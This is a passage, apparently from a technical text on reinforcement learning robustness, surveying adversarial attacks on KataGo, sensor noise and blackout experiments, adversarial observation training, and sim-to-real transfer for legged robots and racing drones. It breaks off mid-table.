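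The resulting strategy is called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, because KataGo badly misjudges how vulnerable it is. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, and could still win when KataGo used 10 million steps. The attacker nevertheless loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

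KataGo's failure matters for comparing learned policies with planning because its search uses an exact model of the game, so a model error can't explain the failure. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and if the network evaluates a ring of stones incorrectly in all of them, searching further ahead may not help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of training games from hand-made positions containing these rings. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly than a convolutional network, which combines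 information from small neighbourhoods. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search steps per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
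| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, but none withstood every new attack. After training on hand-made positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and most new attackers won less often than the original had. The nine-round defence, combined with a deeper search, almost completely stopped the separately trained attacker. Successful attackers usually needed far less computation than the programs they beat. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much as its opponent.

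Most of the new attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never reach the positions that would expose an error they share. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Human players handle the same variations easily, and a novice can learn the defence from a simple explanation.

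## Experiments with noisy, missing and misleading sensor readings

A policy can fail even when the world works exactly as it did in training, because its sensor readings are wrong, incomplete or full of irrelevant detail. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes that policies designed as if the agent could see the full state tend to do worse with noisy readings. Sensors also change with age. For example, a camera can drift out of calibration.

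The delivery robot could meet four problems of this kind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Problem | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Each distance reading is a few centimetres too long or too short | Averaging several readings, or training with similar noise |
| Missing readings | The camera image goes black | Memory, or a second sensor |
| Irrelevant visual change | New posters cover a wall | Training on altered images |
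| Perturbations chosen to do harm | Someone alters the image to make the robot turn the wrong way | Training that stops small input changes from altering the action |

### Random noise and the cost of preparing for it

The steering rule from the theory section, u = −kx, shows why noise training has a price. Suppose the wheel response b is 1 and the robot measures its distance from the centre with a random error n, drawn afresh at each step. Then

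x′ = x − k(x + n) = (1 − k)x − kn

If the measurement error n has a standard deviation of σ, the robot's position error settles at a standard deviation of σ√(k/(2 − k)), where k is the gain. With σ = 10 cm, that is 10 cm for k = 1, 7.1 cm for k = 2/3 and 3.3 cm for k = 0.2. A gain of 1 is perfect with clean readings, but it copies every measurement error into the robot's position. A gain of 0.2 smooths out the errors but is slow to correct a real deviation. Training with noise favours the lower gain, and the policy then does worse when the readings are clean.

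A policy with memory can also smooth the readings by averaging them. The average of four independent readings of the same distance has half the error of a single reading, but averaging cannot remove an error that is the same every time.

Rodić's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (2025), compared two remedies, adding a recurrent network and training with noise. On CartPole, the return of ordinary PPO fell from nearly 500 with clean readings to about 160 with the strongest noise. PPO with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, scored 229 less than ordinary PPO with clean readings but 132 more with the strongest noise. Its return was below 300 throughout, so it was steady partly because it performed poorly even with clean readings. In a highway-driving simulator, the return of ordinary PPO fell from about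 30 to 10, while that of PPO trained with noise stayed above 18.

The thesis is a small study, with five training runs per agent, and it gives two different values for the training noise. The type of noise also matters. The developers of the racing drone Swift, covered in a later section, modelled their noise on errors measured in real flight.

### A maze where the sensors fail

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, tested navigation with two kinds of sensor failure. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10 × 10 m maze without hitting anything. At the start of each episode, the simulator placed a square zone at random, and the robot's sensor failed whenever the robot was inside it. The largest zone, 7 × 7 m, covered about half the maze.

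One set of policies used lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These policies received 20 readings from a half-circle around the robot, and the exact distance and direction of the goal. Inside the zone, the simulator added noise of up to 5 m to each reading. The researchers compared PPO with TD3, another model-free method, which learns a score for each action and trains its policy to choose high-scoring actions.

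Policies trained on clean readings reached the goal in 83.0% of noise-free episodes with PPO and 87.2% with TD3. In the largest noise zone, 7 × 7 m, their success rates fell to 35.2% and 51.4%. Training with 3 × 3 m noise zones raised PPO's success rate in the largest zone to 54.0% but lowered its noise-free rate to 68.0%. TD3 did worse in every test after training with noise, including those with noise.

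### Stopping in the noise or driving on blind

The robot's behaviour changed in a way that the success rates don't show. Wisniewski and colleagues plotted the robot's path in 100 episodes for each combination of PPO policy and test.

| Training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean | 7 × 7 m zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 × 3 m noise zones | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
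| 3 × 3 m noise zones | 7 × 7 m zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The policy trained without noise tended to stop when it encountered noise and wait until time ran out. The policy trained with noise kept driving without reliable readings, so it succeeded nearly twice as often as the other policy but also crashed more than twice as often.

Training favoured driving on because the reward penalised standing still for a whole episode as much as crashing. The robot received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, and it lost 1/50 at each step, which added up to 1 over the full 50 steps. If we ignore the step penalties in episodes that ended early, the average reward in the largest zone was (26 − 24 − 50)/100 = −0.48 for the clean-trained policy and (49 − 51)/100 = −0.02 for the noise-trained policy. If each policy's behaviour had stayed the same, stopping would have been the better policy only if the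 penalty for a crash had been more than about 2.7 times the penalty for running out of time.

Wisniewski and colleagues call the riskier behaviour unacceptable where safety is critical, and they are right that a higher success rate can conceal it. But they suggest that the clean-trained policy stopped because the noisy readings were unlike anything in its training. It had not learned to be careful, and nothing in its training ensured that unfamiliar readings would make it stop instead of speed up. A designer who wants the robot to stop when its sensors fail should include sensor failures in training and penalise crashes more than delays.

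### Camera blackouts and DreamerV3

The other policies used only a camera, whose image turned completely black inside the zone. The researchers kept the goal in the centre of the maze because PPO could not learn to find a randomly placed goal from images in 500,000 steps. DreamerV3, a version of the world-model agent Dreamer, was the only method that could.

DreamerV3 also had the highest success rates in the blackout tests. After clean training, its success rate fell from 90.8% without blackouts to 73.2% with 3 × 3 m blackout zones, while TD3's fell from 88.8% to 68.4%. Every method did badly with larger zones. The next table gives the success rates after training with 3 × 3 m blackouts.

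| Agent | No blackout | 3 × 3 m blackout |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 82.4% | 73.2% |
| PPO | 71.0% | 69.2% |
| PPO with an LSTM | 72.4% | 58.6% |

The results for policies trained on clean readings are weak evidence that a world model makes a policy more robust. DreamerV3 lost 18 percentage points in the blackout and TD3 lost 20, a small difference given that the standard error of DreamerV3's blackout score was 6.8 points. DreamerV3's lead was clearer after training with blackouts. But DreamerV3 also has memory and a different network, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of that lead came from predicting what would happen next.

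Another test used a simpler map without obstacles, with the blackout zone around the goal. PPO trained on clean images reached the goal in all 100 episodes with a working camera but in only 5 with a 3 × 3 m blackout, because the robot stopped soon after the image went black. After training with blackouts, PPO succeeded 75 times by driving in circles inside the zone. Every black image is the same input, so a policy without memory keeps choosing much the same speed and turn, which would explain the circles. Circling works in an empty space but would be dangerous among obstacles.

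### When clean training beats practice in the noise

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite result. The name reflects the idea that a tennis player might prepare better for a windy outdoor match by practising indoors. The researchers built simple versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, with 60 variations in all, and compared two agents on each noisy game, one trained on that game and the other on the normal version. In many cases, the agent trained without noise scored higher.

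In these experiments, the researchers added noise to the transition function rather than to the observations, so the agent always saw the true position of everything on the board. Before each game, they added small random numbers to the probabilities of moving from one state to another, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. As a result, a ghost in Pac-Man could occasionally jump to a place it could not normally reach.

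The two studies are therefore compatible. Noisy lidar readings are unfamiliar to a policy trained without noise, and training with noise can teach it how to respond to them. In the noisy Pac-Man, the readings are accurate and many board positions are familiar, so what the agent learned in the normal game can still apply.

Noise in the transitions also slows learning, because a good move sometimes leads to a bad result by chance. If the noise raises the standard deviation of the return after a move from 20 to 100, an agent needs 25 times as many tries to estimate the move's value equally well. This could explain why agents learn better in the less noisy game, although Bono and colleagues did not test this directly.

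They attribute this to exploration. The noise-trained agent tended to win when the two agents had tried different actions in different states, and the clean-trained agent tended to do as well or better when they had tried mostly the same ones. But they report a positive correlation (0.43 in Pac-Man) between the difference in exploration and the clean-trained agent's advantage, while their explanation implies a negative one.

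Most of the agents stored a separate score for every state and action instead of using a neural network. An appendix reports consistent results for DQN, a deep reinforcement learning method, in Pac-Man, but Bono and colleagues still list deep reinforcement learning as an open question. TD3's results in the maze suggest that training with noise can also hurt performance when the noise is in the sensors, perhaps for different reasons.

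### What memory and extra sensors add

Wisniewski and colleagues trained both ordinary PPO and PPO with an LSTM with blackouts, and the LSTM version did worse in the blackout test, even though a robot that remembers the last clear image should be able to cross a short blackout. They also failed to find a learning rate at which the LSTM version could learn from lidar. In ForkWorld, recurrent networks similarly fell short even when researchers gave them the missing information.

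Memory has helped in other tests. *MEMBOT* (2025) cites earlier work in which LSTM policies beat both memoryless policies and classical filters when sensor readings dropped out, but adds that few benchmarks test such dropouts thoroughly. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tested a policy that generates long sequences of actions, which it can keep following when a reading is missing. On a set of hard robot-arm tasks, its success rate was 48% with a 0.35 probability of missing observations and 46% with a probability of 0.7.

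Estimating the hidden part of the scene can also help, though perhaps not by much. In *Shotcrete Guidance in Harsh Environments with Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Hanut and colleagues simulated a robot spraying concrete with 80% of each observation hidden. Their method reconstructs the surface and gives more weight to policies whose reconstructions are more certain. With it, the robot finished in 1,985 seconds on average, compared with 2,035 for ordinary PPO and 2,057 for MPC, which had to use a short planning horizon to run fast enough. These averages come from only four trials.

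A second sensor can supply information that memory cannot, such as the position of an obstacle that has just moved. Combining readings from several sensors is called sensor fusion. However, one bad camera can corrupt the combined estimate, so the agent has to detect which sensor to ignore.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use DreamerV3's world model to decide. At each step, the model predicts a description of the current situation from what came before, then revises it using the new readings. The size of the revision is called surprise:

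surprise = KL(description after the readings ‖ description predicted beforehand)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for a set of sensors that produces less surprise and ignores the rest. During training, the researchers hide sensors at random so that the agent learns to act without them.

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, with up to five failed sensors and at least one working. Ordinary DreamerV3's scores often fell to near or below zero as more sensors failed. An agent that had trained with randomly hidden sensors, but couldn't choose which to ignore, still had trouble with glare and delayed images. The surprise-based agent had the highest scores overall. Delayed images lowered every agent's score, probably because an old image can look normal.

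With a single sensor, the agent can reject a bad image and rely on the model's prediction until a good image arrives. The prediction gradually drifts away from reality, so this suits short failures. In these tests, corrupting more of the images generally did more damage than corrupting each one more severely. The agent might also reject an accurate image because it shows something surprising, such as a child running into the road, and so ignore an event it needed to respond to.

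Another approach is to repair the image before it reaches the policy. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested this on a pretrained robot policy by adding noise and blocking patches of the image partway through a task. Restoring the image improved success after the fault began and had little overall effect on undisturbed runs.

### Training a policy to ignore the scenery

New posters on a wall don't hide anything, so neither memory nor a second sensor directly addresses the problem. The usual remedy is image augmentation, which alters the training images in ways that should not change which action is right. For example, if the delivery robot should turn left at a corner, the training program can overlay a faint photograph of a beach on the camera image and still train the network to turn left. A network that relies on the colour of the wall will then make mistakes, and training will push it towards features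 that are still recognisable in the altered images, such as the edge of the pavement.

*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes several versions of image augmentation. DrQ averages its estimates of an action's value over several altered copies of an image. SODA separates augmentation from learning the policy, and TLDA alters only the pixels that seem irrelevant to the task. TLDA's restriction is useful because augmentation relies on the designer's judgement of what is irrelevant. Changing colours at random, for example, is a bad idea if the robot has to obey traffic lights. *DeGuV* (2025) notes that a wider range of images also makes training more complex and requires more experience.

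In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) compared model-free and model-based agents, all trained on clean scenes, under seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. Their method is different from VIGOR-MPC. The table shows average returns for some of the agents on simulated movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks from Robosuite.

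| Agent | Type | Movement tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Model-free | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | Model-free | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | Model-free | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 | Model-based | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | Model-based | 635 | 64 |
| VIGOR | Model-based | 778 | 132 |

Park and colleagues argue that a visual change does more harm to an agent that plans with a learned model. The change first distorts the agent's internal description of the scene, and the model then carries that distortion through each predicted step. If each step multiplied the error by 1.5, the error would be about 3.4 times as large after three steps.

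VIGOR adds two training rules to TD-MPC2 to prevent this. Half the images in each batch get a small random shift, and the other half get both a shift and an overlay. The model is trained to predict the same future from either kind of image, and its image encoder is trained to produce matching representations of both versions of a scene. Applying the shift and overlay to every image instead gave only 48% of VIGOR's performance on the movement tasks.

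In these results, how an agent was trained on images mattered more than whether it had a model of its environment. DreamerV3 did slightly better than DrQ-v2 but clearly worse than SVEA and SRM, two model-free methods designed to cope with visual change. A few good results raised even VIGOR's mean on the arm tasks to 132, while the middle half of its results averaged only 59.

Augmentation also helps on real robots. *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of a set of recorded robot demonstrations with altered versions, keeping the amount of data and training the same. With distracting objects in view, the success rate rose from 18.0% to 45.3% over 150 trials, and in familiar scenes it rose from 66.7% to 76.7%. These policies learned from recordings rather than rewards, but they also relied on irrelevant scenery.

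### Perturbations chosen to do harm

Random noise rarely alters a network's input in the most harmful way, but an attacker can search for the most harmful change. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* models such attacks as a state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is s, an adversary shows the agent another state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within 1 cm of the true ones. The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. This adversary changes only what the agent observes, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP changes the environment's dynamics.

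For a fixed policy, the worst adversary is well defined, and its effect can be calculated by repeatedly applying a Bellman equation. Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal with true readings earns nothing once the adversary swaps the readings, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward. Sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state, because protecting the agent in one state makes it do worse in another.

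The paper's practical method therefore aims for something simpler, which is to keep the action stable when the reading changes slightly. The theory section's bound on the effect of sensor noise gives the reason: the loss is small if the action probabilities barely change. For an agent that scores each action, let a* be its choice with the true reading. Training adds the penalty

max over readings z in B(s) of [highest score of any other action at z − score of a* at z]

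Suppose the robot scores braking at 5.0 and driving on at 4.8, but a slightly altered image changes the scores to 4.9 for braking and 5.1 for driving on. Driving on now scores 0.2 higher, so the penalty is at least 0.2. Training reduces the penalty until braking scores higher by a small margin for every permitted image. SA-PPO, the version for PPO, penalises changes in the average action instead.

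The experiments compared random noise with deliberate attacks of the same maximum size on three simulated robots.

| Robot | PPO, clean | PPO, random noise | PPO, strongest attack | SA-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

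Random noise barely reduced PPO's return, but the strongest attack cut it by more than three-quarters, so a test with random noise is a poor measure of safety from an attacker. SA-PPO did much better under attack and lost no return with clean readings. Simply attacking PPO during half of its training steps worked very badly. Its return with clean readings fell to 174 on Hopper, and the Walker2d agent scored below zero.

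An attacker can also hide readings instead of altering them. In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) trained agents against an adversary that chose which readings to remove. On three simulated control tasks, these agents coped better with such attacks than agents trained with readings missing at random.

### Protection against attacks does not cover everything

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with ordinary changes to the image, such as altered brightness, slight blur or a small rotation. These changes could be as damaging as an attack computed to mislead the agent. In the game BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4° cut an ordinary agent's average score to 2, compared with 15 under the attack.

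Korkmaz then tested agents trained to resist attacks. When every pixel was brightened by between 3.1 and 20 levels, one such agent's performance collapsed completely, while an agent with ordinary training was almost unaffected. In the original Atari experiments, this kind of training protected against changes of at most one brightness level out of 255 per pixel, so larger changes fall outside the protection. Korkmaz also points out that attacks tend to add fine detail to an image, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole image. Training against one may leave a network more sensitive to the other.

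Korkmaz concludes that training against attacks makes policies less robust than ordinary training, and repeats in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that such training limits generalisation. The brightness result supports this, but other results are mixed. With blur in BankHeist, the ordinary agent lost 98% of its score, while one attack-trained agent lost only 0.3%. In most of the other comparisons at fixed settings, every agent lost nearly all of its score, so those comparisons are little help in judging which kind of training is better. Korkmaz had chosen those settings for their effect on the ordinary agents.

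## Transfer from simulation to real machines

Most of the tests described so far took place in games and simulators, where researchers could change one thing at a time. When a policy is transferred from a simulator to a real robot, many things change at once. The robot's mass, friction and motor strength differ from the simulated values, its sensors are noisier, and its commands take effect after a delay. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

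Robot policies still train mostly in simulation because model-free training needs so much experience. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot on 1.2 billion simulated time steps. At the robot's 100 decisions per second, that is about 139 days of continuous walking, which a desktop computer simulated in 24 hours. A simulated robot can also fall any number of times without breaking.

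### Domain randomisation step by step

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare for the gap. Let ξ stand for the physical properties that might differ between the simulator and the robot, such as body mass, friction underfoot and motor strength. Training then goes as follows:

1. The designer chooses a distribution p(ξ), often just a minimum and a maximum for each property.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a value of ξ. One simulated robot might get a slippery floor and weak motors, another a heavy load.
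3. The policy controls the robot without receiving ξ, and the program records what happens.
4. An algorithm such as PPO updates the policy using episodes from many different draws.
5. After many rounds, the designer freezes the network and installs it on the real robot.

The objective is to

maximise over policies π: the average, over ξ drawn from p(ξ), of the return of π under ξ

If the real robot's properties lie within the ranges sampled in training, the robot counts as one more draw from those ranges. A policy without memory has to compromise between the draws, as with the lower steering gain in the theory section.

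Policies that use a camera also need visual variety. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, used 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures. It also varied the simulated camera's position slightly around the measured one, in case the real camera shifted.

*GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example, in simulation, of the benefit of varying physical parameters during training. A quadrotor has to balance a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response times vary by up to 10%. One policy trained with fixed values and another with values that changed every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random values, the second policy scored 643 on average and the first 440. The second policy's average reward during training was 7% lower, which suggests that varying the values reduces performance. But the two policies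 trained under different conditions, so this difference doesn't measure how much worse the second would perform than the first on a standard quadrotor.

### How wide should the ranges be?

Designers often choose the ranges by judgement, and their choices vary widely. The table compares the ranges for Kumar and colleagues' robot, the four-legged robot with an arm in *ODYSSEY* (2025), and the two-legged robot in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

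| Study | Friction coefficient | Change in mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 12 kg robot | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0 to 6 |
| *ODYSSEY* | 0.4 to 2.0 | −5 to 5 |
| Dai and colleagues, narrow, 19 kg robot | 0.4 to 1.2 | −1 to 3 |
| Dai and colleagues, wide, 19 kg robot | 0.05 to 1.5 | −1 to 20 |

Rubber on dry concrete has a friction coefficient of about 1, so the first range runs from roughly the grip of ice to several times the grip of rubber on concrete.

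Dai and colleagues tested the effects of a range that is too narrow or too wide. In simulation, their robot had to carry a 15 kg load or walk on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, both of which were outside the narrow range. With policies trained on that range, the robot nearly always collapsed under the load, and it slipped and fell in about half of the low-friction tests.

The wide range covered both conditions, but the policies trained on it made the robot walk on its knees. Kneeling lowers the centre of mass, which helps the robot stay up whatever the load or floor. Dai and colleagues counted kneeling as a failure because the task was to walk upright. Their reward penalised contact between the ground and parts other than the feet, but a heavier penalty might have prevented the kneeling, so the wide range may not be the only cause.

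In a robotics text, Lee advises measuring the robot first, then randomising only around the uncertainty that remains. Lee also recommends preserving the links between properties when randomising, because implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. Fujinami and colleagues' theorem for linear systems, which favoured a suitable spread around estimated values, supports this approach. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a way to automate it by fitting the randomisation distribution p(ξ) to recordings from the real machine before training starts.

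Training on measured properties without randomising them is risky because the estimates may be wrong. Dai and colleagues also trained policies on properties fitted to recorded motion. This worked well for the load, but on the slippery floor the fitted friction coefficient was 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policies failed every time.

Wide ranges can also stop a policy from learning at all. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore starts with the default values and widens the ranges once the policy succeeds often enough. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, multiplied the size of their random variations by a factor c that rises towards 1:

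new c = cᵈ, with d between 0 and 1

If c starts at 0.1 and d = 0.5, for example, the factor goes 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and so on. The policy learns to walk under mild variation first.

### A teacher that knows the physics

A policy with memory can avoid much of the compromise by inferring friction and load from how the robot's joints respond to commands. Learning to do this by trial and error is difficult. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues found that a network given a long history of sensor readings failed to learn to cross rough ground in a reasonable time when they trained it directly.

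They avoided this problem by training two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first, called the teacher, runs only in simulation and receives information that the real robot lacks, including the shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. One part of its network compresses this information into a short list of numbers, and another part uses the list and the ordinary sensor readings to choose an action. The teacher learns quickly through reinforcement learning because it has all the information it needs.

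The second policy, the student, receives only a history of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors. It has no camera. It learns by supervised learning to reproduce both the teacher's action and the teacher's compressed list:

loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's list − student's list)²

During this stage, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the correct action for each situation. The student's early mistakes put the robot in awkward positions that the teacher would have avoided, so the student also practices recovering from them.

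As training progressed, the simulator adjusted the terrain to favour ground that the policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time. All the simulated terrain was rigid, but the real ANYmal robot walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, which made up 22.7% of the total weight. Training had included no such load.

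Lee and colleagues conclude that a simulator may not need to reproduce the full variety of the physical world. This is plausible for walking. A foot that sinks into mud may produce much the same joint readings as a foot that meets the ground lower than expected, which happened often to the student on the simulated hills and steps. The argument is weaker for hazards with no simulated equivalent, and Lee and colleagues note that their robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

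### Adapting within a second

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) uses separate networks to estimate the physics and to choose actions. Kumar and colleagues first trained a policy together with an encoder, a network that compresses 17 numbers describing the load, motors, friction and terrain into eight. They then trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of movements and commands. On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to act 100 times a second.

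Tests in simulation compared Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) with other methods over a slightly wider range of conditions than in training. The conditions also changed more often within an episode than they did in training.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true physics | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical values themselves | 56.5% |
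| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) closed about 80% of the performance gap between plain domain randomisation and a policy that knew the physics. It also did much better than a policy that estimated the 17 physical values directly. Some combinations of these values have the same effect on how the robot should walk, and the robot may be unable to distinguish them however long it walks. The eight numbers that RMA estimates instead need to capture only the differences that matter for the action, as in Yamin and colleagues' theorem about memory.

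Kumar and colleagues observed the estimate change when the real robot stepped onto an oily plastic sheet. Two of the eight numbers shifted, the robot recovered its rhythm, and the numbers stayed at their new values while the floor remained slippery. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of trials. It could also carry 12 kg, its own weight, after training with at most 6 kg. It did less well going down steps on a hiking trail, succeeding in 70% of trials. It had not trained on stairs and had no camera to detect them in advance.

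### Walking with unreliable vision

Miki and colleagues gave ANYmal a map of ground heights built from its depth sensor data. Such maps are often wrong. Snow can leave them empty, tall grass appears as solid ground, and an overhanging branch appears as a wall. A policy that treated its map as accurate would make the robot stumble in all these cases.

The student therefore trained with deliberately corrupted maps. In 60% of episodes the errors were small, in 30% the map was offset under each foot, and in the other 10% it carried almost no usable information. The student's network includes a gate, a set of learned weights between 0 and 1 that multiply the information from the map. When what the robot senses through its legs conflicts with the map, these weights can drop toward 0 so that the robot relies on its legs instead.

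In one test, the researchers put a foam block in front of the robot, and its map showed the block as a solid step. When the robot's foot sank into the foam, the network's estimate of the ground height dropped immediately and stayed low after the foot had lifted. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest. With an accurate map, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, whereas Lee and colleagues' blind controller began to fail at 20 cm. It also walked twice as fast as the blind controller on flat ground.

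Separate software builds the map and estimates the robot's position, so this policy is not end-to-end. This separation made it possible to swap one kind of depth sensor for another without retraining, but it also discards detail. The map can't show what lies behind an edge, and Miki and colleagues warn that the policy acts as if the ground continues there, so the robot may step off and fall.

### Developments since 2022

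Newer methods change how the student benefits from the teacher's information. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only one round of training. The critic, which estimates returns during training, receives the true physics, while the policy receives only the robot's sensor readings. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the policy still has all its inputs on the real machine. However, if the critic has much more information than the policy, rewards alone may not be enough to teach complicated movements.

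*Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) combines the approaches. Its student learns from rewards, from the teacher's actions and from the teacher's internal description of the terrain. For the first few rounds of training, the student only imitates the teacher.

All these policies keep the same weights once they are on the robot. Dai and colleagues instead retrain the policy for each new condition. They run 20 versions of it on the robot for about 30 minutes in total, use the recordings to correct a learned model of the dynamics, then continue training the policy inside that model. The table gives success rates for their simulated robot.

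| Method | 15 kg load | Friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% (kneeling) | 0% (kneeling) |
| RMA, trained on the wide range | 70% | 95% |
| Physical values fitted to data | 96% | 0% |
| Retraining in a corrected model | 97% | 99% |

RMA trained on the same wide range as the kneeling policies and mostly walked upright, which is good evidence that inferring the physics reduces the need for caution. Retraining did better still, particularly with the load, but it is not zero-shot. On the real robot, the original policy failed every trial, while the retrained policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled sheet. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Retraining also requires running the robot for half an hour in conditions where it is likely to fall, and Dai and colleagues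 list safer data collection as future work.

Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) judge in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that reinforcement learning has made four-legged walking reliable in diverse environments, especially when the shape of the ground is known. They are less optimistic about simulation than Lee and colleagues. Current simulators still can't reproduce soft ground, feet tangled in vegetation, or cluttered places where a robot has to recognise what it is stepping on. Two-legged robots have less room for error on such terrain because they need precise footholds.

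### One racing policy for many tracks

A walking robot mainly has to cope with changes in the ground and the physics, while a racing drone has to cope with gates that are in different places on each track. Learned policies such as Swift, which the next section covers, have raced at champion level on tracks they trained on. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (June 2026), Green, Xing and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested whether one policy could fly tracks it had not trained on.

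Policies trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks, and two experiments indicate why. When the researchers added a gate to the Figure8 track, exactly on the path the drone already flew, the drone passed through it and then crashed, although it only had to carry on as before. A policy trained on another track, BigS, turned right at the first gate of a new track that went left, because BigS starts with a right turn. Each policy seems to have memorised one trajectory as a sequence of observations and actions.

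The general policy trained on 96 tracks at a time. A generator drew a smooth closed curve through random points and placed gates along it, which guaranteed that a smooth route existed. The training program replaced a track when the policy had stopped improving on it. To detect this, it calculated the rank correlation ρ between time and the track's last 600 rewards, which is near zero when the rewards are flat. It then switched tracks with probability

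1/(1 + 1,000ρ²)

This is 1 when ρ = 0 but only 9% when ρ = 0.1, so a track that still produces steady progress usually stays.

In simulated tests on 40 unseen tracks, the version of the policy that received the drone's exact motion and the positions of the next two gates succeeded in 69.8% of runs. The version that received an 84 × 84 image succeeded in 60.8%. Environment as Policy, an earlier method that also adapts the tracks during training, succeeded in 2.4%.

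Green and colleagues tested the image-based policy only in simulation. The simulated image showed the next gate at full brightness and later gates progressively darker, so the policy did not have to work out their order. The policy also received the drone's orientation and velocity, which a real drone would have to estimate. Of the 40 test tracks, 31 came from the same generator as the training tracks, so they measure generalisation within a family of layouts. Moving gates and new obstacles remain untested.

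The next table gives average lap times in seconds on four tracks designed by people, counting successful runs only.

| Track | Specialist, simulated | General policy, simulated | Earlier method, simulated | General policy, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
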